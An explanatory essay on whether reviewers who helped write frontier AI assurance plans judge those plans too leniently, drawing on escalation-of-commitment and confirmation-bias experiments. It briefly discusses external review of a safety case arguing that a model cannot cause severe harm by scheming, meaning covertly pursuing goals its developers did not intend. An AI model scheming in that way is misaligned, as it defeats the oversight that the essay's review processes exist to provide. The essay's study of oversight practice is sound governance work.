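# Reviewer commitment to assurance plans they helped write

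## What reviewers help to write, and how commitment could affect their verdict

In an assurance plan, the developer of a hazardous system sets out the evidence and argument that will show the system is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written such plans for decades, and companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to do the same. Someone else then reviews the plan and the results of carrying it out. The reviewer may work for a regulator, an audit firm, a government institute or a nonprofit.

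In many cases, the reviewer helped write the plan or argument under review. Such a co-author reviewer knows things about the plan that an outsider has to work out, but may also be more lenient, meaning less likely to find an inadequate plan inadequate. Rejecting the plan would mean rejecting some of his or her own work. A fresh reviewer, who had no part in writing or approving the plan, has no such stake in it.

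### Safety cases, templates and evaluation plans

The most complete kind of assurance plan is a draft safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The arguments link evidence, such as test results, to that objective. The scope states the conditions under which the arguments hold, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards. The developer has the burden of proof, because readers are to presume the system unsafe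 until the argument convinces them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument template as a reusable blueprint for a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one for the claim that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. The argument breaks this claim into risk models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For instance, a technical non-expert might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Each risk model leads to proxy tasks, such as "capture the flag" hacking exercises, and each proxy task leads to an evaluation with a measured result. Every step rests on a side-claim, for example that the exercises resemble real attacks. The template also has a place to record defeaters, which are doubts that would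 break a step in the argument if they proved correct.

Templates go out of date. For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) concluded that arguments from inability will probably no longer work for the most capable systems.

An evaluation plan is narrower and covers the testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says the plan should identify the question, the system version, the intended use, the affected populations, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators should record the plan before testing begins, and document and justify any later change.

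None of these documents comes with a mechanical test of whether it is good enough. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and constructed examples in which nine of them gave implausible answers. Reviewers still have to use their judgement, which leaves them room to be lenient. Buhl and colleagues accept that inadequate safety cases might sometimes pass because the verdict depends on judgement.

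### Why the two sides agree plans early

The most obvious reason is lack of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun the ones that broke, so they have to think the tests through before they get the model.

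Reviewing a whole argument takes longer still. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had six people review one published safety case for a day a week over three months, about four person-months for a single round of comments. In that case, Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers had little contact with the company, so they spent effort reconstructing things they thought a developer should supply, such as an analysis of the routes to harm. They wrote that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case over gaps they found very early and asked for the missing material. Early contact also helps the developer, which can find out that its reviewer will not accept a certain test before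 spending months running it. Barrett and colleagues left open how early reviewers should join.

Early agreement can also improve the tests, because some evidence is available only if someone planned to collect it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that information about a deployed system's failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable unless the developer gathered it from the beginning.

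Contact between reviewers and developers is increasing. Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, and Illinois will require yearly third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An evaluator who works inside the company or returns every year will find it hard not to influence the next plan.

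### Degrees of authorship

Reviewers help to write plans to very different degrees, and some only comment on a draft. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI was retraining the model itself to estimate how dangerous a malicious actor could make it, and asked METR to criticise the method. METR sent 17 recommendations, each of which had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for advice rather than independent tests because few organisations outside the large labs have the infrastructure for such experiments. A reviewer who comments on a draft has a stake in the advice the developer took and may resent the rejection of the rest, so the resulting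 bias need not always be towards leniency.

Other reviewers supply a checklist, as happened early in the work behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Someone who wrote the checklist but none of the answers might judge every answer strictly but be slow to notice a missing item. Helping to write general standards is a weaker form of the same involvement. METR (2025) has supported AI companies in developing their safety policies, and its staff contributed to two standards for evaluations.

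A reviewer contributes more by choosing the tests. In the scheme of Kalkar and colleagues, the independent evaluator prepares the evaluation plan, so the evaluator is responsible if the tests miss a danger. A reviewer may contribute even more by writing part of the argument. Four of the seven people who wrote the cyber template worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that also tests frontier models. If a developer filled in that template and the Institute reviewed the result, it would be judging reasoning that its own staff helped devise.

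Finally, a reviewer may sign a plan without writing any of it. Regulators of nuclear power and of oil installations have to approve a safety case before licensing a facility's construction or operation. A regulator that approved the case for construction is no longer a fresh reviewer when it considers the operating licence. Signing a plan may commit a reviewer more strongly than writing ten pages of comments on it, because withdrawing a signature is an official act that others will notice.

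### Inadequate plan, missing work, failing results

A reviewer who comes back to an agreed plan can reach three unfavourable conclusions: that the plan was inadequate, that the developer did not carry it out, or that the results fail the agreed standard. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

DeepMind's safety case rested on the premise that a model can't cause severe harm without both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Barrett and colleagues countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a single faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone having to hide anything. Their objection is to the plan itself, so it would stand even if DeepMind ran every test faithfully and got a reassuring score on each.

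A reviewer who helped write a plan has less to lose in checking whether the developer carried it out than in judging the plan itself, because a finding that the developer ignored good advice does not embarrass the adviser. After OpenAI published its method for gpt-oss-120b, METR went through the six most urgent recommendations it had made, classed five as implemented and one as partially addressed, and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the model. But this kind of check cannot replace a judgement of the plan. Buhl and colleagues make the same point about safety frameworks, the company-wide policies from which many plans derive. They insist that a developer show both that it followed the framework and why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

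Failing results are the easiest of the three to recognise if the plan contains a precise threshold, but loose criteria allow a reviewer to be lenient about results too. METR's remaining complaint about gpt-oss-120b was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classing a model as highly capable in biology. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. The verdict could also depend heavily on the choice of test. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had scored above the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations.

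Commitment is most likely to keep a reviewer who helped write the plan from finding it inadequate, because only that finding directly judges the reviewer's own work. A plan can also become inadequate after everyone has agreed to it. A reviewer who accepted an inability argument in 2024 made no mistake by that year's standards, but would still have to reconsider it once models became more capable.

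### Better plans or kinder reviewers

If co-author reviewers reject fewer plans than reviewers who had no part in the writing, they may be lenient. Their help may also have improved the plans, so that fewer deserve rejection. An invented example shows how much it matters which explanation is right.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 plans that developers write without reviewers are inadequate. Reviewers catch 80% of these, so they reject 32 and pass the other 8. Now suppose that reviewers help write the plans, and that this cuts the number of inadequate plans to 20.

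| | Inadequate plans | Share detected | Rejected | Bad plans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No co-writing | 40 | 80% | 32 | 8 |
| Co-writing, no leniency | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Co-writing, break-even | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Co-writing, marked leniency | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Co-writing that improves nothing | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |

If co-author reviewers detect a share *d* of inadequate plans, the number of bad plans that pass is 20 × (1 − *d*). This equals the original 8 when *d* is 0.6, so co-writing does net harm if detection falls below 60%. The break-even rate depends on how much the help improves the plans. It would be about 73% if the help had reduced the 40 inadequate plans only to 30, and 20% if it had reduced them to 10.

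The last row of the table shows why measurement is hard. Reviewers reject 16 plans if they halve the number of bad plans and stay strict, but also if they improve nothing and become very lenient. Four bad plans pass in the first case and 24 in the second, but a researcher can't tell the cases apart by counting rejections. To separate them, the researcher must either identify inadequate plans without relying on the reviewers' verdicts, for instance by planting known flaws, or give the same plan to co-author reviewers and fresh reviewers.

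The example leaves out wrongful rejections of sound plans, the resubmission of revised plans, and differences in how much harm bad plans can do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses wrongful rejection alongside wrongful approval, and a lenient reviewer presumably rejects fewer sound plans. The choice of measure is also debatable. With co-writing and 50% detection, 10 of the 90 approved plans are bad (11%), compared with 8 of 68 (12%) without co-writing. Co-writing therefore puts more bad plans into use, but someone relying on a single approved plan is slightly less likely to have a bad one.

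A subtler omission is that reviewers who help write a plan remove the flaws they can see, so the remaining flaws are disproportionately ones they are bad at seeing. Even without any commitment to the plan, their detection rate could fall from 80% to 50%.

### Commitment and other sources of leniency

Commitment here means an attachment to a plan that comes from having helped to make or approve it. Psychologists have studied several processes that could make a committed reviewer lenient. People may persist with a course of action after evidence that it is failing (escalation of commitment), weigh new evidence in favour of what they already believe (confirmation bias), or value an idea more because it is theirs (the ownership effect). Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for the risk that people judge their own earlier work too kindly.

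Reviewers can go easy on a plan for several reasons, chiefly money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and states that no payment depends on the results. Experts may also own shares in the company under review, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in it. Careers and friendships matter too, because the field is small. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors, with shared social networks and similar schools of thought about AI risk. A reviewer may hope for a job at the developer, or may not want to tell a friend that months of work were wasted.

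Removing one of these pressures can leave the others in place. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses a large amount of free model access from the companies. It also prototyped the approach that many developers have since based their safety policies on. Refusing the companies' money does not remove METR's intellectual stake in that approach, whether or not the stake ever affects its verdicts.

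Leniency should follow a different pattern depending on whether it comes from money, friendship or commitment. A reviewer who fears losing a client's fee has reason to be lenient towards all of that client's plans, including those the reviewer did not help to write. A reviewer who is lenient out of friendship should remain so when the friend moves to another employer. A reviewer who is committed to a plan should be lenient towards that particular plan, even if someone else starts paying for the review. The remedies also differ. Handing the review to a colleague in the same firm who did not help to write the plan addresses commitment but leaves the firm's financial interest unchanged. A comparison between reviewers who helped to write a plan and reviewers who did not therefore isolates the effect of commitment only if both groups are paid by the same party and have the same career prospects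 and friends.

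## Escalation of commitment: persisting with a choice one is responsible for

Much of the reason for expecting reviewers to be lenient about plans they helped write goes back to Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw, an organisational psychologist, reported an experiment in which business students put more money into a company's failing division if they had picked that division themselves. Researchers who study escalation of commitment use the term "responsibility effect" for the finding that people persist more with a failing course if they chose it. A reviewer who helped choose the tests in an assurance plan, and then learns that the tests are missing something, is in a roughly similar position.

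### Staw's experiment

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which reused Staw's case materials, describes the experiment, in which about 240 students read about a fictitious company with falling earnings. The company had two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and its directors had approved an extra $10 million for research and development. Half of the students played the executive choosing which division would get the money. They looked at ten years of sales and profit figures, gave the whole sum to one division, and wrote a brief reason. The other students learned that a different executive had already made this choice.

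The story then moved forward five years. Within each group, a random half read that the division that had received the extra money had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss. The rest read the opposite. Everyone then had another $20 million to split between the two divisions however they chose.

Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail put 64.8% of the new money (about $13.0 million) back into the same division. Students whose choice had succeeded put in 46.0% (about $9.2 million). Bad results made less difference among students who had inherited the first choice. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) summarise the central result, which is that people gave far more to the failing division if they had chosen it than if someone else had.

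Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the next dollar, and that a sensible person could have argued for either. Nobody can say, then, that $13 million was the wrong amount. But two groups with the same figures divided the money differently, and that difference needs explaining.

### Self-justification

Staw proposed that people want to justify what they have already done. Taking money out of a failing division means admitting that the first decision was a mistake, while putting more in leaves a chance that the division will recover and the decision will turn out to be right. Students who inherited the first choice, or whose own choice did well, have no mistake to admit. If so, the extra money should come mainly from people who chose the division and saw it fail, which is the pattern Staw reported.

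Some people justify their past choices so they can keep thinking of themselves as competent, while others mostly want their bosses to think so. For a manager in the second group, persisting may be rational even when it is bad for the company, because a recorded failure could hurt the manager's career. Keeping a reviewer's verdict confidential would therefore help a reviewer who is afraid of looking foolish, but would do nothing for one who can't bear to have been wrong.

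*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and concluded that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that neither is necessary for it. A reviewer who did not help write a failing plan could therefore persist with it too, though presumably less often.

### Rating an employee one chose

Reviewers appraise work rather than hand out money, so the closest experiments are those in which managers rate the work of an employee they had earlier chosen to hire or promote.

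Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman ran the first of these in 1982. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes the design. Students played the vice-president of a retail company and promoted one of three fictitious candidates to manage a store. They then received figures suggesting that the manager was doing badly, and were asked to recommend a pay rise and bonus, judge the manager's potential for further promotion, and forecast the store's sales and profits. A control group did the same after reading that a predecessor had made the promotion. The students who had chosen the manager themselves recommended larger rewards, rated the manager's potential more highly, and forecast higher sales and profits.

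The forecasts are the most interesting part for reviewers of safety arguments. Students could award a pay rise out of kindness or to save face, but a forecast is a statement about what will happen. If choosing the manager really did change what students expected, they were misjudging the evidence as well as being kind to the manager. However, they had no money at stake, so they could inflate a forecast without losing anything.

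The 1982 design also left open whether the choosers were too kind or the control group too harsh. Schoorman (1988) studied supervisors' ratings of their real employees in a large public-sector organisation. Compared with supervisors who had played no part in hiring the employee, those who had taken part and agreed with the decision gave higher ratings. Those who had taken part and disagreed gave lower ratings, though this effect was weaker.

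Schoorman's study has the advantage of real supervisors, real employees and an actual appraisal form. But, as Angelovski and colleagues note, it had no independent measure of how good the employees were. Supervisors may have agreed to hire the better candidates and objected to the worse ones, then rated both groups accurately. They may also have given more help to the people they had wanted to hire.

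*Bias in Performance Ratings* (Slaughter and Greguras, 2008) was another laboratory study, in which 210 participants chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a second session, each participant rated the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected, or a third person whose application they had never seen. Participants rated the chosen salesperson too highly but did not rate the rejected one too low, so the study did not reproduce the negative bias in Schoorman's data.

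Angelovski and colleagues supplied the missing outside standard. In their experiment, a manager read six applicants' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire and recommended one of them. That applicant joined the manager's team, along with one the manager had passed over and one the manager had never had to consider. All three then read a two-page business case and answered two open questions about it in writing. The manager scored the answers from 0 to 100, knowing who had written each one, and three outside experts scored them without knowing. The researchers measured the manager's bias as the gap between the manager's scores and the experts' scores.

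Managers were biased in all four versions of the experiment, either in favour of the person they had recommended or against the one they had passed over. In one version they were still biased even though they lost money for every point by which they missed the experts' average. Paying managers according to how well their team did, or having them write answers to the case themselves, made them stricter with everybody, so the bias shifted from favouring the recommended person to marking down the other. Managers who did better at the task were more biased, so expertise may not protect a reviewer. The experimenters suggest that these managers were also more confident in their hiring decision.

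This is the appraisal study most similar to judging a safety argument, because the managers marked written reasoning that had no single correct answer. Their marks also contained considerable random error. Managers in the accuracy version earned €30 minus €1 for each point by which their marks differed, on average, from the experts'. The experimenters chose the €30 from earlier sessions so that managers would earn about €12 on average, which implies that a typical manager in those sessions was around 18 points off. A reviewer's verdict on one plan will therefore be weak evidence of whether that reviewer is biased.

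One appraisal study found partly contrary results. In *The Moderating Role of Interpersonal Affect*, Siqueira and Lucena (2022) asked 200 Brazilian management professionals and academics to judge a hypothetical employee. Those who had supported the employee's earlier promotion gave about the same performance ratings as those who had played no part in it. But they were more likely to promote the employee again, especially if they liked the person. If reviewers behave like this, a co-author could list a plan's weaknesses accurately and still recommend approval, so a researcher who compared only the lists would miss the leniency.

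### Later tests of Staw's result

Attempts to repeat the investment experiment have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which Staw had seen the strongest effect, where people had made the first choice and then received bad news, and observed no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Singer and Singer's 96 participants put 46% of the money back into the failing project, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

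Armstrong and colleagues expected escalation to occur in marketing too. They kept Staw's figures but changed the investment to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 business students in all. Every student made the first choice. In some versions the results covered five years, as in Staw's study, and in others five quarters, in case people persist longer when they think it is too early to judge.

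| Experiment | Reinvested after bad results | Reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw (research and development) | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students, years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates, years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates, quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand, years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand, quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
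| Product design, years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In only two of the seven comparisons, students reinvested more after bad results than after good ones, as Staw had found. Both used quarterly results, but the difference between the quarterly and yearly comparisons could easily have been due to chance. On average, students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones.

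The students did not respond to failure by investing more, but they hardly reacted to it either, and on average they still gave the failing division slightly more than half of the money. A reviewer whose opinion of a plan stayed the same after bad news about it would still be too lenient. The marketing experiments cannot show whether responsibility caused this indifference, because they had no group that inherited the first choice.

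Białek and colleagues included a group who had not made the first choice themselves. They translated Staw's scenario into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, after dropping 60 who had rushed or taken implausibly long. Participants gave somewhat more money to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly (*p* = 0.018). Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.83), and it did not matter more after bad results than after good ones (*p* = 0.70).

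Defenders of Staw's result could object that Białek and colleagues left out the step in which participants write down a reason for their first choice. The team dropped it on the grounds that Staw's hypothesis doesn't mention it and that writing might improve people's memory of the information. But if people escalate in order to justify themselves, writing down their reasons might be part of what commits them, and co-author reviewers nearly always write down theirs. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect in the crucial comparison, between choosers and inheritors who both got bad results. It had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect, 0.26 standard deviations, in a comparison between its two halves, but the crucial comparison involves about half as many people.

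More recent work is slightly more favorable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered (its methods were fixed before data collection), found partial support for Staw's claims. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) mainly studied what happens when the decision maker changes, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes their results as mixed.

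Białek and colleagues list other discrepancies. One team found escalation among German but not Chinese participants. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) tested the related sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. The same people who showed the effect in hypothetical stories showed the reverse when they made actual decisions in the laboratory. Staw's students were also responding to a hypothetical story, so the $13 million they allocated is a poor guide to what people do when something is at stake.

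*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that covers more than 35 years of research on what makes people escalate. Pooling helps with small samples, but if journals are more willing to print positive results, the pooled effect of responsibility will be too large. Even an accurate average would not show why responsible people persist, because self-justification is not the only explanation that fits.

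The appraisal studies are more consistent than the investment studies, at least for upward bias, and more like reviewing. It seems reasonable to expect some leniency from people judging their own earlier choices, but an effect as large as Staw's would be surprising.

### Preferring the plan or having chosen it

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) offered a simpler explanation for the responsibility effect. People who choose an option generally prefer it, and they may still prefer it after bad results, for the same reasons they chose it. Some people who inherit an option would have picked the other one, and they are happy to switch when the results turn bad. The two groups then differ on average even if nobody is trying to justify an earlier choice.

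Suppose that after bad results, people give $12 million of the $20 million to the division they prefer and $8 million to the other, regardless of who made the first choice. The choosers all prefer the division they chose, so they give it $12 million. If half of the people who inherited the choice would have chosen the same division, the inheritors give it $10 million on average. An experimenter would see a responsibility effect of $2 million, even though responsibility did not change how anyone divided the money.

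In general, the apparent effect is (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*), where *p* is the share of inheritors who would have made the same choice, *a* is what people give to an option they prefer and *b* is what they give to one they don't. With three equally attractive candidates, as in the 1982 promotion study, *p* would be a third, and the same preferences would produce an effect of about $2.7 million. The effect disappears when *p* is 1, so an experimenter can test the explanation by asking inheritors which option they would have chosen and comparing choosers only with the inheritors who agree with them. Experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggested that preferring the original option is one source of escalation.

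Preference does not obviously explain why choosers in Staw's data put more into a division that had failed than into one that had succeeded. Self-justification does explain this difference, but Armstrong and colleagues failed to reproduce it in five of their seven comparisons. The null result of Białek and colleagues is hard to reconcile with either explanation, since both predict that choosers would invest more. Perhaps their participants had only a weak preference after a quick look at some sales figures, and five years of new figures erased it.

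Another appraisal experiment provides the best evidence that preference doesn't fully explain the bias. In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias*, Kramer and Maas (2020) asked participants to play a manager and rate an employee from a performance report. The experimenters decided whether each participant had supposedly recommended for or against the employee's promotion. Participants assigned a recommendation in favour gave higher ratings, and an existing liking for the employee can't explain this because they didn't choose the recommendation. Siqueira and Lucena report that the experiment found no sign that the bias came from paying more attention to the favourable measures. The experiment doesn't show whether recommending someone raises the later rating or opposing someone lowers it.

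For reviewers, the two explanations lead to different expectations about who will be lenient.

| Reviewer | If self-justification is the cause | If preference is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author who favoured the plan | Lenient | Lenient |
| Co-author who argued against it and lost | Strict, unless he or she feels responsible for it | Strict |
| Fresh reviewer who would have written the same plan | Strict | Lenient |
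| Fresh reviewer who would have written a different plan | Strict | Strict |

Neither explanation predicts that a co-author who argued against the plan and lost will become its defender. An exception is someone who objected in the meetings but then signed the plan, who may feel responsible for signing and may start looking for reasons why it was right. The closest real case is in Schoorman's study, where supervisors who took part in a hiring decision and disagreed with it rated the employee lower than uninvolved colleagues did. Co-authors of the same plan may therefore judge it differently, and a committee that wants to know which of them can still judge it severely would need a record of who argued for what when it was agreed.

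A reviewer who warned against a set of tests and was overruled, however, may enjoy finding that they failed, and may reject a plan that is good enough. Slaughter and Greguras found no such bias against the rejected candidate, but Angelovski and colleagues did in some versions of their experiment. For a very dangerous system, a developer and a regulator might accept a few wrongful rejections in return for a reviewer motivated to find faults.

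The third row of the table matters more for practice. If people stay attached to a failing plan because they prefer it, then a fresh reviewer with the same training and the same views about which risks matter will be nearly as lenient as the co-author. Because there are few AI evaluators, it is easy to appoint such a reviewer by accident. An easy way to find someone with a lower *p* would be to ask candidates, before they see the agreed plan, how they would have tested the system.

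A reviewer who had no part in writing a plan may also take on other people's commitment to it. In three of the four versions of the experiment by Angelovski and colleagues, team members scored one another's answers too, and they favoured the person the manager had recommended, though they had no part in the recommendation. They gave the recommendation more weight than their own reading of the answers. Białek and colleagues mention a related finding by Olivola (2018), that people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time and money into it.

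### Investing money and judging an argument

Staw's executives could give a division another $13 million, which might help it recover, so some of what looks like self-justification could be an ordinary attempt at rescue. A reviewer's approval, by contrast, does not make a system safer. The closest a reviewer comes to reinvesting is asking for one more test or another month of repairs when the plan needs replacing. Such a request can be sensible, so this form of escalation is hard to recognise from outside.

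The decisions also differ because an investor can move $1 million from one division to the other, while a reviewer usually has to accept or reject a plan. A small bias therefore matters only for plans near the pass mark. Suppose reviewers score plans out of 100 and pass those that reach 60, and co-authors add five points to the score a plan deserves. The verdict changes only for plans that deserve between 55 and 60. If there are 20 inadequate plans, of which a strict reviewer would catch 16, and three of those 16 lie in that band, the co-author catches 13, or 65%. If five do, the co-author catches 11, or 55%. In the earlier example, where co-writing halves the number of bad plans, a co-author who catches 65% still does more good than harm, but one who catches 55% does not.

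Reviewers may also be more deeply committed than Staw's students, who spent a few minutes on a fictional company. A reviewer who co-wrote a plan may have worked on it for months, under his or her own name and in front of colleagues, which should strengthen the wish to be proved right. On the other hand, a reviewer who passes a dangerous system may have to answer for it in an inquiry, whereas the students faced no consequences for misallocating $13 million of imaginary money. Responsibility for a plan is also usually shared, so someone who supplied 3 of 17 comments can blame the other 14.

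Unlike the choice between two divisions in Staw's experiment, a safety argument can be shown to be wrong. When a critic produces a case of severe harm that the argument had ruled out, a committed reviewer has to answer it or give way. This should limit how long self-justification can last, provided that someone produces the counterexample. Staw's students received the bad news in a table, with the losses already added up, but reviewers mostly have to discover the failure themselves, by asking a question that is not in the plan. A reviewer who is attached to the plan may never discover the failure, and so may approve the plan without having persisted with anything he or she knew to be failing.

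## Confirmation bias: how people read evidence about a plan they have accepted

Confirmation bias could keep a reviewer from noticing that a plan is failing. The reviewer might look mostly for evidence that the plan works, or might consider evidence on both sides but examine the favourable evidence less critically. If the plan omits a hazard, a reviewer who has learned to think about the system in the plan's terms might never think of it either.

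A one-sided search is the easiest of these to catch, because a supervisor can check which documents the reviewer asked for. No similar record shows how generously the reviewer read them or which questions nobody thought to ask.

### Looking for evidence

For many years, researchers believed that people responsible for a failing choice look for information that defends it, mainly because of an experiment by Conlon and Parks (1987). The experiment used a version of Staw's story about the company with two divisions. Before dividing the second sum of money, participants could choose among five pieces of information, two about the project's future and three about its past. People who had picked the project and seen it fail mostly asked about the past, while everyone else mostly asked about the future. Conlon and Parks concluded that the people responsible for the failure wanted to justify their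 original choice.

Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, doubted Conlon and Parks's conclusion, partly because that study had only 12 people in each condition. Also, the item that people responsible for a failure requested most often was a report on why research projects had succeeded or failed over the last five years, which anyone deciding whether to keep paying for research would want to read. When Schultze and colleagues asked other students to rate how useful the five items were for making a good decision, this report scored 7.9 out of 10, against an average of 6.2 for the rest. The students also thought that information about the past was less suitable for self-justification than information about the future.

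Schultze and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 269 students, about two-thirds of whom could ask for information. Each of these picked one item from the original list and one from a new list of four expert opinions, two defending the first investment and two calling it a mistake. Among students whose own choice had failed, 39% asked for a supportive opinion, compared with 46% of the others. (The paper's text and table seem to swap some of the group labels, but on either reading at least 61% of the students whose choice had failed asked for a critical opinion.)

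The second experiment made bias more likely to appear. All 204 students received bad news about the first investment, which some had chosen themselves and others had inherited. To make the choosers feel more involved, the experimenters told them that their photograph and their decisions would feature in a conference presentation. The students could then read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of which recommended putting more money into the failing division. They read 5.8 reports on average and split them almost evenly between the two sides, whether or not they had made the first choice. The experiment had a 94% chance of detecting a medium-sized bias. The choosers still gave the failing division more money than the students who had inherited the choice.

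Schultze and colleagues suggest that people want to be unbiased, or at least to appear unbiased, and that reading equal numbers of reports from each side is an easy way to achieve either. A reviewer's request for the critics' evidence as well as the developer's is therefore only a weak sign that the reviewer is fair-minded.

### Weighing what one has found

In the third experiment, 164 students chose four of eight reports and rated each from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise. The baseline came from 20 people who rated the reports without making an investment decision. Each student's bias was the average amount by which they overrated favourable reports and underrated critical ones, compared with this baseline. The students' choice of reports was again balanced, but choosers' ratings leaned towards reinvestment by 0.40 points, while inheritors' ratings almost exactly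 matched the baseline (*p* = 0.02 for the difference).

In the fourth experiment, 204 students each received two favourable reports and two critical ones. The experimenters varied the quality of the reports, so some made a coherent economic case and others were weak and contradictory. One weak report strongly recommended investing after saying that the Mongolian and Tibetan markets had provided no impulse.

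| Experiment | Students | Rating bias, choosers | Rating bias, inheritors | Given to failing division, choosers | Given to failing division, inheritors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 204 | not measured | not measured | €10.00m | €8.56m |
| Third | 164 | +0.40 | −0.01 | €11.48m | €8.66m |
| Fourth | 204 | +0.17 | −0.31 | €10.05m | €7.74m |

Schultze and colleagues reproduced the responsibility effect in all three of their experiments, while Białek and colleagues failed to find it. One difference is that Schultze and colleagues kept Staw's step of having choosers write down their reasons, at least in the first experiment. The other two largely followed the same procedure.

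Biased reading explained part of this effect. When Schultze and colleagues took the ratings into account, the estimated influence of having made the first choice shrank by about a third in the third experiment and by nearly 40% in the fourth. The rest must have another cause, and people in many earlier studies escalated without having any reports to interpret.

The fourth experiment gives some reason to doubt that choosers had already decided to reinvest and rated the reports to match. Students gave the failing division about €2.3 million more when the favourable reports were strong than when they were weak, and about €1.9 million less when the critical reports were strong. If they had already made up their minds, the strength of the reports would probably not have changed how much they gave.

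These figures give a rough check on the size of the effect. Strengthening the two favourable reports raised their ratings by 2.1 points, and so raised the average across all four reports by about 1.0. If a rise of that size is worth €2.3 million, the 0.48-point gap in bias between choosers and inheritors is worth about €1.0 million. The same calculation with the critical reports gives €0.7 million. Choosers gave €2.3 million more than inheritors, so biased reading would account for 30% to 45% of the difference, close to the estimate from the statistical analysis.

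The bias is small for any single report, at four-tenths of a point out of ten, but its consistency is more worrying for a review. Reading more reports does not help if the reviewer misjudges all of them in the same direction. However, the choosers responded to the quality of the reports about as much as the inheritors did, so a strong criticism should still influence a committed reviewer.

It is less clear who misjudged the evidence. In the fourth experiment, the choosers did not differ significantly from the baseline, while the inheritors judged the favourable reports too harshly. Schultze and colleagues suggest adding 0.22 points to everyone's score because the baseline readers had rated the critical reports slightly higher. This adjustment is hard to justify because the bias score already measures departures from those readers' ratings. Without it, the experiment shows that choosers interpreted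 the evidence more favourably than inheritors did, but does not establish that their interpretation was too favourable.

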